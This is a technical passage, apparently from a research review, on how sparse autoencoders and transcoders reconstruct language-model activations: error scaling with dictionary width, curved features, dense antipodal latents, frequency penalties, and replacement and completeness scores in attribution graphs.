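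Transcoders' Jacobian match appears to decline with size, which the rank limit does not explain because it depends on L0, not width. The match of MOLTs was more stable. Wider transcoders may reconstruct outputs using more specific latents, whose read directions have less to do with how the layer computes those outputs.

### Wider transcoders find few new stable latents

Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the width of TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping the number of active latents at 64. They call a latent that nearly copies a neuron a neuron feature. The share of neurons with at least one neuron feature rose from 78% with 32,000 latents to 93% with 256,000, and did not rise further with a million.

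The number of latents that recur from a different random start also grew slowly.

| Latents | Recurring latents | Neuron features | Share of activations from recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 14% |

A dictionary about 32 times wider has only 2.2 times as many recurring latents, and they account for a smaller share of all activations. The widest transcoder has 22,000 recurring latents, close to the 20,480 there would be if each of the layer's 10,240 neurons had one latent for positive activations and one for negative activations.

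These figures measure how closely latents match each other or neurons, so we can't tell from them how the reconstruction error changes. But by 256,000 latents, the transcoder has at least a rough copy of nearly every neuron's direction. If the error is still large at that size, the limit of 64 active latents is a more likely reason than missing neuron directions.

Training probably affects these results too. The number of neuron features falls from 14,200 to 11,500 between the two widest dictionaries, although the wider one has room for all of them. When transcoders with a width of 256,000 started training with read directions copied from neurons, they converged faster, and the share of latents with a read direction fairly close to a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. So the latents a wide transcoder learns depend heavily on where training starts.

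### Curved features

Rare features and dense contributions are not the only possible causes of a slow decline. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They begin with features that are either on or off and need one latent each. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the best dictionary with N latents learns the N most common ones. The features it misses have a total frequency of roughly

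Σ_{i>N} i^−(1+α) ∝ N^−α

Under this assumption, the error from rare features follows a power law with no floor. With α = 0.25, this error halves every time the dictionary gets 16 times wider, like the shrinking part of the example above. But a long tail of extremely rare features, like the San Francisco coffee shops in Olah's argument, could have a much smaller α, and its contribution to the error would then look almost constant.

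A feature manifold is a feature whose values trace a curve or a higher-dimensional surface, such as a circle for the days of the week. An SAE can approximate it by tiling it with many latents that each cover a small part. If one latent is active at a time, eight latents spaced evenly around a circle leave 5% of the squared length unexplained on average, and sixteen leave 1.3%. With n latents, the error falls roughly as n^(−2) on a circle and as n^(−2/d) on a d-dimensional manifold, because halving the spacing between latents takes more additional latents in higher dimensions. For d = 50, the error falls roughly as n^(−0.04), the same exponent that Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise.

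Michaud and colleagues show that manifolds can also prevent an SAE from learning rare features. Suppose each feature's loss falls as n^−β when it gets n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N, and the total loss falls as N^−α. If β is smaller than α, the SAE reduces its loss more by adding latents to common manifolds than by learning rare features. The total loss then falls as N^−β, and the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation with α = 0.5 and a single manifold with a small β, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The error would then contain rare features that need only one latent each, and widening the dictionary would barely reduce this part of the error.

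Whether this happens depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and on some higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The second case is probably more realistic, since features differ in how strongly they are active.

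Extensive tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical write directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found relatively few such latents. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. They don't settle whether real SAEs lose many latents to manifolds, but I think their result makes it less likely that low-dimensional manifolds take up most of a dictionary.

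Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature accounts for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error falls as the dictionary widens. However, each layer had so few dictionary widths that it is hard to tell whether error is levelling off at a high floor or still falling slowly. They could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, layers with greater curvature had higher floors, but the order would match in both models by chance about once in 36 times.

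Their experiment with artificial data separates the effects better. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 150 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. A manifold's intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and its curvature mainly determined the error with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. Zaher and colleagues do not call the remaining error a true floor, because the largest dictionary had only 4,096 latents.

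This shows that curvature can leave error behind, but it doesn't rule out that flat data can too, because none of the manifolds had more than 16 dimensions and the SAE had 32 active latents to cover them. Dense content spread over hundreds of dimensions would be flat and still need more than 32 active latents. Such content may also affect the curvature measurements in Gemma, which are based on how far nearby activations depart from the best flat approximation. Small independent contributions in many directions would increase that departure even without any curved feature.

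### How to tell the explanations apart

The shape of the error curve isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because very rare features, high-dimensional manifolds and noise can all give exponents near 0.04. Their predictions differ more about which tokens improve as the dictionary grows and what else reduces the error.

| Source of the error | Effect of more latents at the same L0 | What else should reduce it |
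|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Large improvements on the few tokens that contain newly learned features | More training text that contains those features |
| Curved features | Gradual improvements wherever a common manifold is active, with new latents close to old ones | More active latents per manifold |
| Poor training | Unpredictable | Longer or better-tuned training at the same width |
| Dense small contributions | Almost none | More active latents, with small improvements on nearly every token |

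The most useful experiment would vary width and L0 separately, train every dictionary to convergence and record the improvement on each token. If widening the dictionary a hundredfold improved only scattered tokens, while doubling L0 slightly improved nearly all of them, that would suggest the error comes more from dense contributions than from rare features. Repeating the experiment from several random starts would help identify training error, because averaging the reconstructions cancels mistakes that vary between starts but leaves error that they share.

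An MLP layer allows a more direct test because we know every neuron's contribution. On each token, researchers could add up the contributions of all neurons outside the 128 most active and compare this sum with the transcoder's error. If the remaining error comes from dense computation, it should resemble the sum more closely as the transcoder gets wider and learns everything else. A rare feature spread over many weak neurons could produce the same resemblance, but only on the tokens where it occurs. To support the dense computation explanation, the resemblance would therefore have to hold on most tokens, and the part of the error that matches the sum would have to span many more dimensions than the transcoder has active latents.

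## Are latents that fire on most tokens features or artefacts?

A small share of the latents in a sparse dictionary are active on a tenth, a third or half of all tokens, which is odd because the training method is designed to keep most latents off. These frequently active latents may represent signals present in the model on most tokens, or they may be a by-product of training the dictionary.

### Why training for sparsity produces dense latents

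An L0 penalty limits only the average number of active latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that the penalty is proportional to the latents' mean firing frequency and does not depend on how widely the frequencies vary. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on 0.1%. They note that much the same applies to TopK SAEs.

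The earlier threshold rule shows how much variance a direction needs to get a dense latent. Suppose the activation's component along a direction is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the penalty drops every contribution smaller than √λ. A latent for the positive side then fires on more than 10% of tokens if s is above about 0.78·√λ. With λ = 0.05, it fires on 41% of tokens if s is 1, on 13% if s is 0.2 and on 1.3% if s is 0.1.

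Dense latents could capture the strongest directions of a dense signal while its low-magnitude content stays in the error. Suppose a signal fills 2,000 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. With the same penalty, the first 32 directions, which hold half of the signal's variance, get dense latents. The latents for the hundredth direction each fire on 1.3% of tokens and those for the two-hundredth on less than 0.1%, so most of the variance in the later directions stays in the error. Finding dense latents doesn't rule out dense content in the error, and may be a reason to look for it there.

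### Pairs of opposite latents

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, is the most detailed study of these latents. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their results concern Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, though they also trained TopK SAEs on that model and on GPT-2.

The reported figures for layer 25, the model's last, imply that about 105 to 125 latents are dense. These make up less than 1% of the dictionary, but they must account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

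Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, which read nearly opposite directions and also write nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent i a score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(read_i, read_j)·cos(write_i, write_j)

If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same pattern appears in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma.

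The pairs make sense because latents can't be negative, so a signed quantity needs two of them. If the quantity is spread evenly around zero, neither latent can be active on more than half of all tokens. Together, the two latents represent a single signed number on most tokens.

### Removing the dense subspace

If dense latents were only a by-product of training, a new SAE should learn them again whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They zeroed the activations' components in the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they repeated this with an equal number of non-dense latents.

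The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. This happened with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilized within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training wouldn't have removed them.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that this content is meaningful. Any subspace with enough variance on most tokens would give the same result, even one filled with noise. The control matched the number of latents but not the variance removed. Removing equal variance from other directions would test whether the dense subspace is special in any way besides its variance.

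*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop forerunner of the study, reports that SAEs trained from different random weights learn much the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. To see why, suppose two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance lie in a plane. A dictionary can use one antipodal pair of latents for each signal, or rotate both pairs by any angle, without changing the average error or the number of active latents. If the signals were sparse, a rotation would make both pairs active whenever either signal was present, so the sparsity penalty would favour the original directions.

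Individual dense latents are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the model's dense features without individually aligning with them. They also suspect that some latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, which would look dense even though each component is sparse.

### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sort dense latents into six classes, using an automatic test for each. The evidence that the model uses the latents varies a lot between classes.

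Some latents track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Researchers found them by projecting activations from 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's write direction, then computing the rank correlation between the projections and the distance from the first token, the most recent newline or the most recent full stop. A latent counts as a position latent if the absolute correlation is above 0.4. Sentence and paragraph latents are common before layer 10, and whole-text latents occur throughout the model.

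In one example, adding newlines that didn't start a new paragraph left a paragraph latent's behaviour unchanged. This suggests that the latent tracks real paragraphs, but it isn't evidence that later layers use the information. A model has an obvious use for this kind of positional information, since the chance of a full stop, for example, depends on how long the sentence already is.

Context-binding latents, found mainly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from text to text. In one passage, a pair of these latents in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

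The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and had it continue the text, first without intervention and then with each latent of a pair strengthened in turn. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the phrases in the passage that had activated the first latent or to those that had activated the second. For the best pairs, when strengthening a latent changed the judgement, the change was in the intended direction more than 75% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For one layer-13 pair the figure was 81.5%.

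For the highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the example phrases came from the same passage and 53–80% when they came from other passages. This fits the idea that the latents mark whichever subject is current, but as Sun and colleagues recognise, a very abstract property with a fixed meaning could produce similar results. The intervention does show that these directions can affect what the model writes.

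**Entropy regulation.** The clearest causal evidence concerns latents that barely affect any particular token's score directly. The model's last step, the unembedding matrix, converts the final vector into a score for every token, and some directions in that vector hardly change the scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents have more than a fifth of their read direction's length in the ten directions that change the scores least. Three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the dense latents in that SAE.

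A component in such a direction can still change the prediction through normalisation, which divides the final vector by its size before the unembedding. Enlarging the component shrinks the rest of the normalised vector, and this brings the token scores closer together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98%. Halving both scores reduces it to 88%, which leaves the ranking unchanged but increases the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

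Sun and colleagues replaced the component along each of these directions with a constant and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens of web text. Some changes were much larger than for 50 random latents. Removing one pair had a particularly strong effect, lowering the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they held the normalisation factor fixed, as this mechanism predicts. Other latents in the class had negligible effects, so the result doesn't explain all of them.

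In the last layer, some latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. The researchers multiplied each latent's write direction by the unembedding matrix and looked for latents where at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens shared a first letter. They found 114. Of these, 21 were dense, which is about a fifth of all the dense latents at that layer. The latent for R is active on 16% of tokens.

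The model's weights show the direct effect of these latents on the output, but the researchers didn't test the effect of removing them. More specific versions, such as one for tokens starting with "br", fire on only 0.6% of tokens. So whether a signal gets a dense latent depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides it.

In early layers, some dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". For many of these latents, this distinction predicted whether the latent was active with an AUC of about 0.8 on about 200,000 tokens of labelled text. The match is decent but far from perfect, and there was no causal test.

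The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* gives a possible reason why ordinary SAEs represent such general concepts poorly. More specific latents may take over part of the general direction, as with the labrador and dog latents in Dorrell's example. The latent for nouns then fails to fire on many nouns, so it is less dense than the concept it represents.

The first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most. One antipodal pair of dense latents usually reconstructs most of it, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. This pair has no obvious interpretation, and changing the dictionary's width or L0 doesn't remove it. Few other dense latents lie mainly in the top five principal components, so dense latents aren't just the few directions with the most variance.

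Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and some latents pass more than one test. The title's claim that dense latents are features is well supported for a few but remains a hypothesis for most.

### Changes across layers

The share of dense latents is fairly steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents represent the same content throughout the model by measuring the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers, using latents active on more than 20% of tokens. The subspaces are similar to one another within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22. Those in the last few layers differ from both groups, as we would expect if the model replaces information about the text with signals that control its output.

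Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents from each layer were almost perpendicular to one another. This comparison is a weak control, because two random samples from dictionaries of 16,384 latents would rarely include the same features even if every feature persisted. Following the same sparse features from layer to layer would be fairer.

### Penalising frequent latents

If dense latents are a flaw, a better training method might remove them. Smith and colleagues added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. For a latent with frequency f, the penalty is proportional to

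f·(1 + f/f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens costs six times as much as under the ordinary penalty, while the cost of one active on 0.1% rises by only 1%.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed nearly all high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

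The penalty also tended to improve interpretability when each latent's score was weighted by how often it fired. Without this weighting, a dictionary with thousands of interpretable but rarely active latents could score well even if a few dense, hard-to-interpret ones contributed most of the reconstruction. In all the SAEs tested, latents that fired more often were harder to interpret on average.

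A dictionary can keep a dense signal by dividing it among rarer latents, so the small loss in reconstruction doesn't show that the dense latents contributed little. Suppose ten latents each represent the signal in a different kind of text and each fire on 5% of tokens. Together they add as much to L0 as a single latent firing on 50% of tokens, but incur only a quarter of the new penalty. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are unsure whether removing dense latents is the right aim.

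A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* similarly objected that if the latents are basis directions for a dense subspace, splitting them moves the dictionary further from the model's features even if interpretability scores improve. A member of the research team replied that this was plausible and described the method as an idea for others to build on. The result is compatible with dense latents being features, because reconstruction hardly suffers if their content has only moved to other latents.

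An L1 penalty might also discourage dense latents, because it grows with the size of each activation. In the LessWrong discussion *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one commenter guesses that it would, but adds that nobody on the team had checked. The threshold rule gives some reason to doubt this, since an L1 penalty shrinks a large contribution without reducing it to zero.

### One direction with infinitely many codes

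A real direction in the activations can still produce arbitrary latents. Delisle and Tan show this for massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, mainly at a few token positions. These values help attention heads focus on certain tokens and can put nearly all the variance along the first principal component.

Their proof starts with activations that lie on a single line, x = a·v, where v is a unit vector. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and define two write directions:

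d₊ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u

d₋ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u

For positive a, both latents fire at strength a/(2·cos θ). The parts along u cancel, and the sum is exactly a·v. Two more latents with the opposite directions reconstruct negative a in the same way. Every choice of θ gives a perfect reconstruction, so there are infinitely many perfect codes. The training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favour any of them over the others, as long as at least two latents can be active.

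Replacing u with another perpendicular vector gives a second perfect dictionary. The cosine similarity between latents from the two dictionaries has magnitude cos²θ, which is 0.03 when θ is 80°. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the same signal perfectly with latents that look unrelated.

The cancellation also distorts tests of importance. Removing both active latents leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves a²/(4·cos²θ), which is about 8.3·a² when θ is 80°.

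Delisle and Tan tested whether latents recur across training runs, using TopK SAEs with 64 active latents trained from several random starts on the middle layers of ten models. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all latents. Each model had 38 to 106 latents partly aligned with the first principal component, and almost none of these recurred.

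Two further experiments support this explanation. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, removing only the part of each important latent that lay outside the main direction caused 88–100% of the damage, as expected if the damage comes from broken cancellation. Adding a penalty on activation size to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed sparsity or error. In the proof, the total activation is |a|/cos θ, which is smallest when the latents point along v, so such a penalty favours one particular code.

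These results are a reason for caution about dense latents, but they don't refute the work on Gemma 2. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, 87–92% of the most important latents recurred, and the 2B model's SAE had two latents closely aligned with the first principal component, which is consistent with the pair Sun and colleagues found. The latents that reconstruct massive activations need not be dense, since in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost exclusively on the first token.

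Still, the proof and the results from different random starts both suggest that a dense subspace can be a real property of the model even if the latents that describe it are partly accidents of training. To test whether the model uses dense content, researchers should therefore intervene on the whole subspace rather than on one latent at a time.

### Do transcoders have the same latents?

The results above come from SAEs on the residual stream, which have to reconstruct a position signal at every layer where it is present. A transcoder needs latents for the signal only if the MLP layer it approximates writes the signal or changes its output in response to it. We therefore can't use the number of dense latents in an SAE to estimate the number in a transcoder at the same layer.

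Massive activations could cause more trouble in transcoders trained on early MLP layers, because those layers write them. One direction may dominate the transcoder's target there. The same non-uniqueness would then arise if the latents can compute the size of the component along that direction from the layer's input.

Antipodal pairs should also look different in transcoders. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron with any matching latents typically had two, one for each sign of its activation. These two latents write in opposite directions but may read from nearly perpendicular ones, as explained earlier for gated neurons. The antipodality score multiplies the cosine between the read directions by the cosine between the write directions, so it would be close to zero for such a pair. Researchers looking for these pairs in transcoders should compare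 the write directions separately.

Latents that copy neurons fire unusually often. Based on the shares that Shabalin and Piotrowski report, they fire on average about 18 times as often as other latents in the late-layer Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and about eight times as often in the 27B one. But they still aren't dense. With 262,144 latents and an L0 of 64, the 4B shares would imply that the average neuron-copying latent fires on less than 0.2% of tokens.

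Counting dense latents in Google's Gemma 3 transcoders wouldn't settle whether such latents are features or artefacts. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google trained every dictionary in the set, including the transcoders, with a penalty that prevented high-frequency latents from forming. If an MLP layer's output contains strong dense signals, these transcoders must represent them with rarer latents, pass them through the skip connection where there is one, or leave them in the error. Some of the error could therefore be dense content that was large enough for a transcoder trained without the penalty to capture.

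A direct test would be to train transcoders on the same layer with and without the frequency penalty, at the same width and L0, and measure how much of each one's error lies in the subspace spanned by the unpenalised transcoder's dense latents. If the penalised transcoder had more error there, that would mean the penalty pushes dense signals out of the dictionary. If the errors were equal, the penalised transcoder would probably have divided the same signals among rarer latents.

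## How much of the attribution in circuit graphs comes from error nodes?

Researchers use transcoders mainly to draw attribution graphs, which trace a model's prediction on one prompt back through active latents to the prompt's tokens. Error nodes in the graph represent the dictionary error, which is whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Across nine sets of transcoders for open models, the typical share of influence on the output that comes from error nodes ranges from 34% to 60%. These figures partly reflect how many steps the graphs contain, so they don't directly measure how much computation the transcoders miss.

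### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by substituting transcoder outputs for MLP outputs. This model diverges from the original because the error at each layer changes the input to every later layer. To correct this for a single prompt, they calculate the error at each layer and token and add it back as a constant vector. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

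They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each attention head takes from each earlier token. With both frozen, a latent's output reaches later latents through linear operations alone, and the only nonlinearities left are the latents' own activation functions.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each token, the errors, and the logits of likely next tokens (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Suppose latent s has activation a_s and write direction d_s, and latent t has read direction e_t. Let M be the fixed linear map that carries a vector from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. The edge between them is

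edge(s → t) = a_s·(e_t · M·d_s)

In a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is the sum of this quantity over all the layers that s writes to before t reads. For an error node, the error vector replaces a_s·d_s. Apart from biases, the edges into a latent sum to its value before the activation function.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen 3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a". In the graph, latents for the word "accountant" feed latents that promote "an", so the model appears to select the noun before it writes the article.

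Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in. The original MLP layer computes the vector in an error node from the layer's input, but the graph includes only the result, so a researcher tracing a prediction backwards can't go past an error node. Each layer has one error node per token, so a 15-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 540 error nodes and only 15 token nodes.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

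A latent can affect the output through many chains of edges, so both scores need a measure of total influence. Ameisen and colleagues' method takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If Â is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

The entry B_{t,v} takes every path from node v to the output t, multiplies the shares along it, and adds up the results.

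Every path starts at either a token or an error node, and paths that start at tokens don't pass through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from tokens. The rest comes from error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node v, let f_v be the share of its direct input that comes from tokens or latents and not from errors. The score averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

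completeness = Σ B_{t,v}·f_v / Σ B_{t,v}

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the sums cover only nodes with inputs, which are the latents and the output. The output has a weight of 1.

In a hypothetical graph with two latents, A and B, the output receives 0.5 of its input from A, 0.3 from B and 0.2 from error. A receives 0.6 from tokens and 0.4 from error, while B receives 0.9 from tokens and 0.1 from error.

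| Node | Weight | Share of input not from error |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The replacement score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. The other 0.43 starts at error nodes: 0.2 reaches the output directly, 0.2 goes through A and 0.03 through B. The completeness score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.37 / 1.8 = 0.76

The result depends on which nodes are included. Leaving out the output would give 0.71. Including the tokens and error nodes would give 0.85, if they are treated as fully explained because they have no error among their inputs.

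The two scores have a simple relationship. Imagine tracing backwards from the output and choosing one input at each node, with a probability equal to its share. The replacement score is the probability that this trace ends at a token. The average number of steps it takes equals the sum of the weights, which is 1.8 in the example. Therefore

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (average number of steps)

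Completeness thus gives the average risk of hitting an error node per step, while replacement depends on the risk over the whole trace.

### Scores for an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues used 260 short pieces of text to compare dictionaries with 300,000 to 10 million total latents, all trained on an 18-layer research model. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved both scores the most. Adding latents also produced large gains, but these gains shrank as the dictionaries grew.

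One prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", and its next word is "telephone". For this prompt, with 10 million latents, the cross-layer graph has a replacement score of 0.61, so error nodes account for 39% of the influence. The per-layer graph has a replacement score of only 0.37, so error nodes account for 63%. Yet the completeness scores are almost the same, at 0.80 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph.

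Together, the scores imply that paths average 2.0 steps in the cross-layer graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. If the per-layer graph's paths had also averaged 2.0 steps, with the same risk of error per step, its replacement score would have been about 0.57. On this prompt, then, most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from shorter paths, and little comes from more complete explanations of each node.

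Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them before reading them. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
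|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

On a single prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, 30% of the weighted input counts as error with default pruning, compared with 13% under the lightest pruning. More than half of the apparent error in the default graph therefore comes from latents that the transcoder found but the researchers removed for readability.

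Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement model without adding the errors back. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

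This 50% does not measure the share of computation that the transcoder explains, because an error's effect on the prediction depends on how close the top tokens are as well as on the error's size. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so later transcoders receive inputs unlike their training data. The average reconstruction error per layer was only about 11.5%, with 88 latents active on each token across all layers.

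### Scores for open models

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated median replacement scores for nine sets of public transcoders, using up to 200 prompts of 8 to 20 tokens for each.

| Model | Replacement score | Share from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.62 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 | 51% |
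| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.60 | 40% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.40 | 60% |

Cross-layer transcoders have the two highest replacement scores. Within the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the score falls as the models get larger. Larger models have more layers, so their graphs may have longer paths. Their MLP layers may also be harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of roughly the same size. We can't separate these explanations using replacement scores alone, but completeness scores would help, since the two scores together give the average path length.

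Much of what the graphs explain in late layers consists of near copies of strong neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 56% to 61% of the latents in the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers closely matched a single neuron, and this share hardly changed with pruning. In early layers, the share was at most a third in each of the nine sets.

Zhuo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 latents per layer, and scored them on the same 100 prompts. Per-Layer TopK activates 10 latents in each of the 36 layers, or 360 in total. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, activates the same total but lets the number in each layer vary. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also lets the total vary between tokens in a training batch, and uses fixed thresholds after training.

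| Method | Latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Error nodes account for 38% to 42% of the influence. Each step has only about a 10% chance of ending at an error node, but that chance accumulates over an average of about four steps, as inferred from the scores.

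Cross-Layer TopK's replacement score is 0.04 higher than Per-Layer TopK's, although their FVUs differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gain to better reconstruction. This is plausible because the method gives more latents to the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. With 10 latents per layer, FVU exceeds 40% in layers 15–19, and Cross-Layer TopK lowers it there by 1.3 to 1.6 points. In exchange, reconstruction gets worse in the last nine layers. The paper gives no error bars for the scores, so it is hard to judge how reliable a 0.04 difference over 100 prompts is.

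### Why more active latents can raise the score

The JumpReLU transcoder has the worst FVU of the four but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues explain this by its larger number of active latents, which gives the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. A more specific reason is how the scores handle positive and negative effects.

Suppose a latent receives a contribution of 20 from another latent, plus 2,000 small contributions of 0.1 with random signs. If each small contribution had its own node, their absolute values would add up to 200, or 91% of the latent's total absolute input. If a single error node contains all 2,000, they mostly cancel before the method takes the absolute value. The error node then typically contributes about 3.6, or 15% of the total, even though the underlying computation is the same.

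Contributions from active latents don't cancel in this way because each latent has its own edge. The scores therefore tend to give less weight to dense low-magnitude computation than to the same total amount of computation divided among latents. This may be one reason error supplies only about 10% of each node's input in the Qwen graphs, even though the transcoders leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Another may be that latents' read directions align better with what other latents write than with the error.

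Summing absolute values can also understate how much a prediction depends on error. If two latents contribute +10 and −10 to a logit and an error node contributes +1, the error node makes up about 5% of the total absolute contribution. But the latents cancel each other, so the error node accounts for the entire net effect.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from neurons, using only the most active ones as latents. They used RelP, a rule for assigning approximate linear effects through the nonlinear parts of a network. Including every neuron raises the replacement score to 1, because no error remains. But a graph with more than 10,000 neurons at every layer and token would be useless as an explanation.

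A fair comparison therefore has to match the number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons on 30 prompts, but TopK transcoders did not. The Gemma Scope result contrasts with the earlier KL results, where pruned neurons with a trained linear map outperformed transcoders. So one representation can work better than another as a replacement for the MLP layers and still produce graphs with more influence from error nodes.

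### How depth and prompt length affect the score

If each step backwards has a 10% chance of ending at an error node, a path avoids error nodes 81% of the time over two steps, 66% over four, and 43% over eight. Paths can be longer in a deeper model, so its replacement score can be lower even if its transcoders are just as accurate at each layer.

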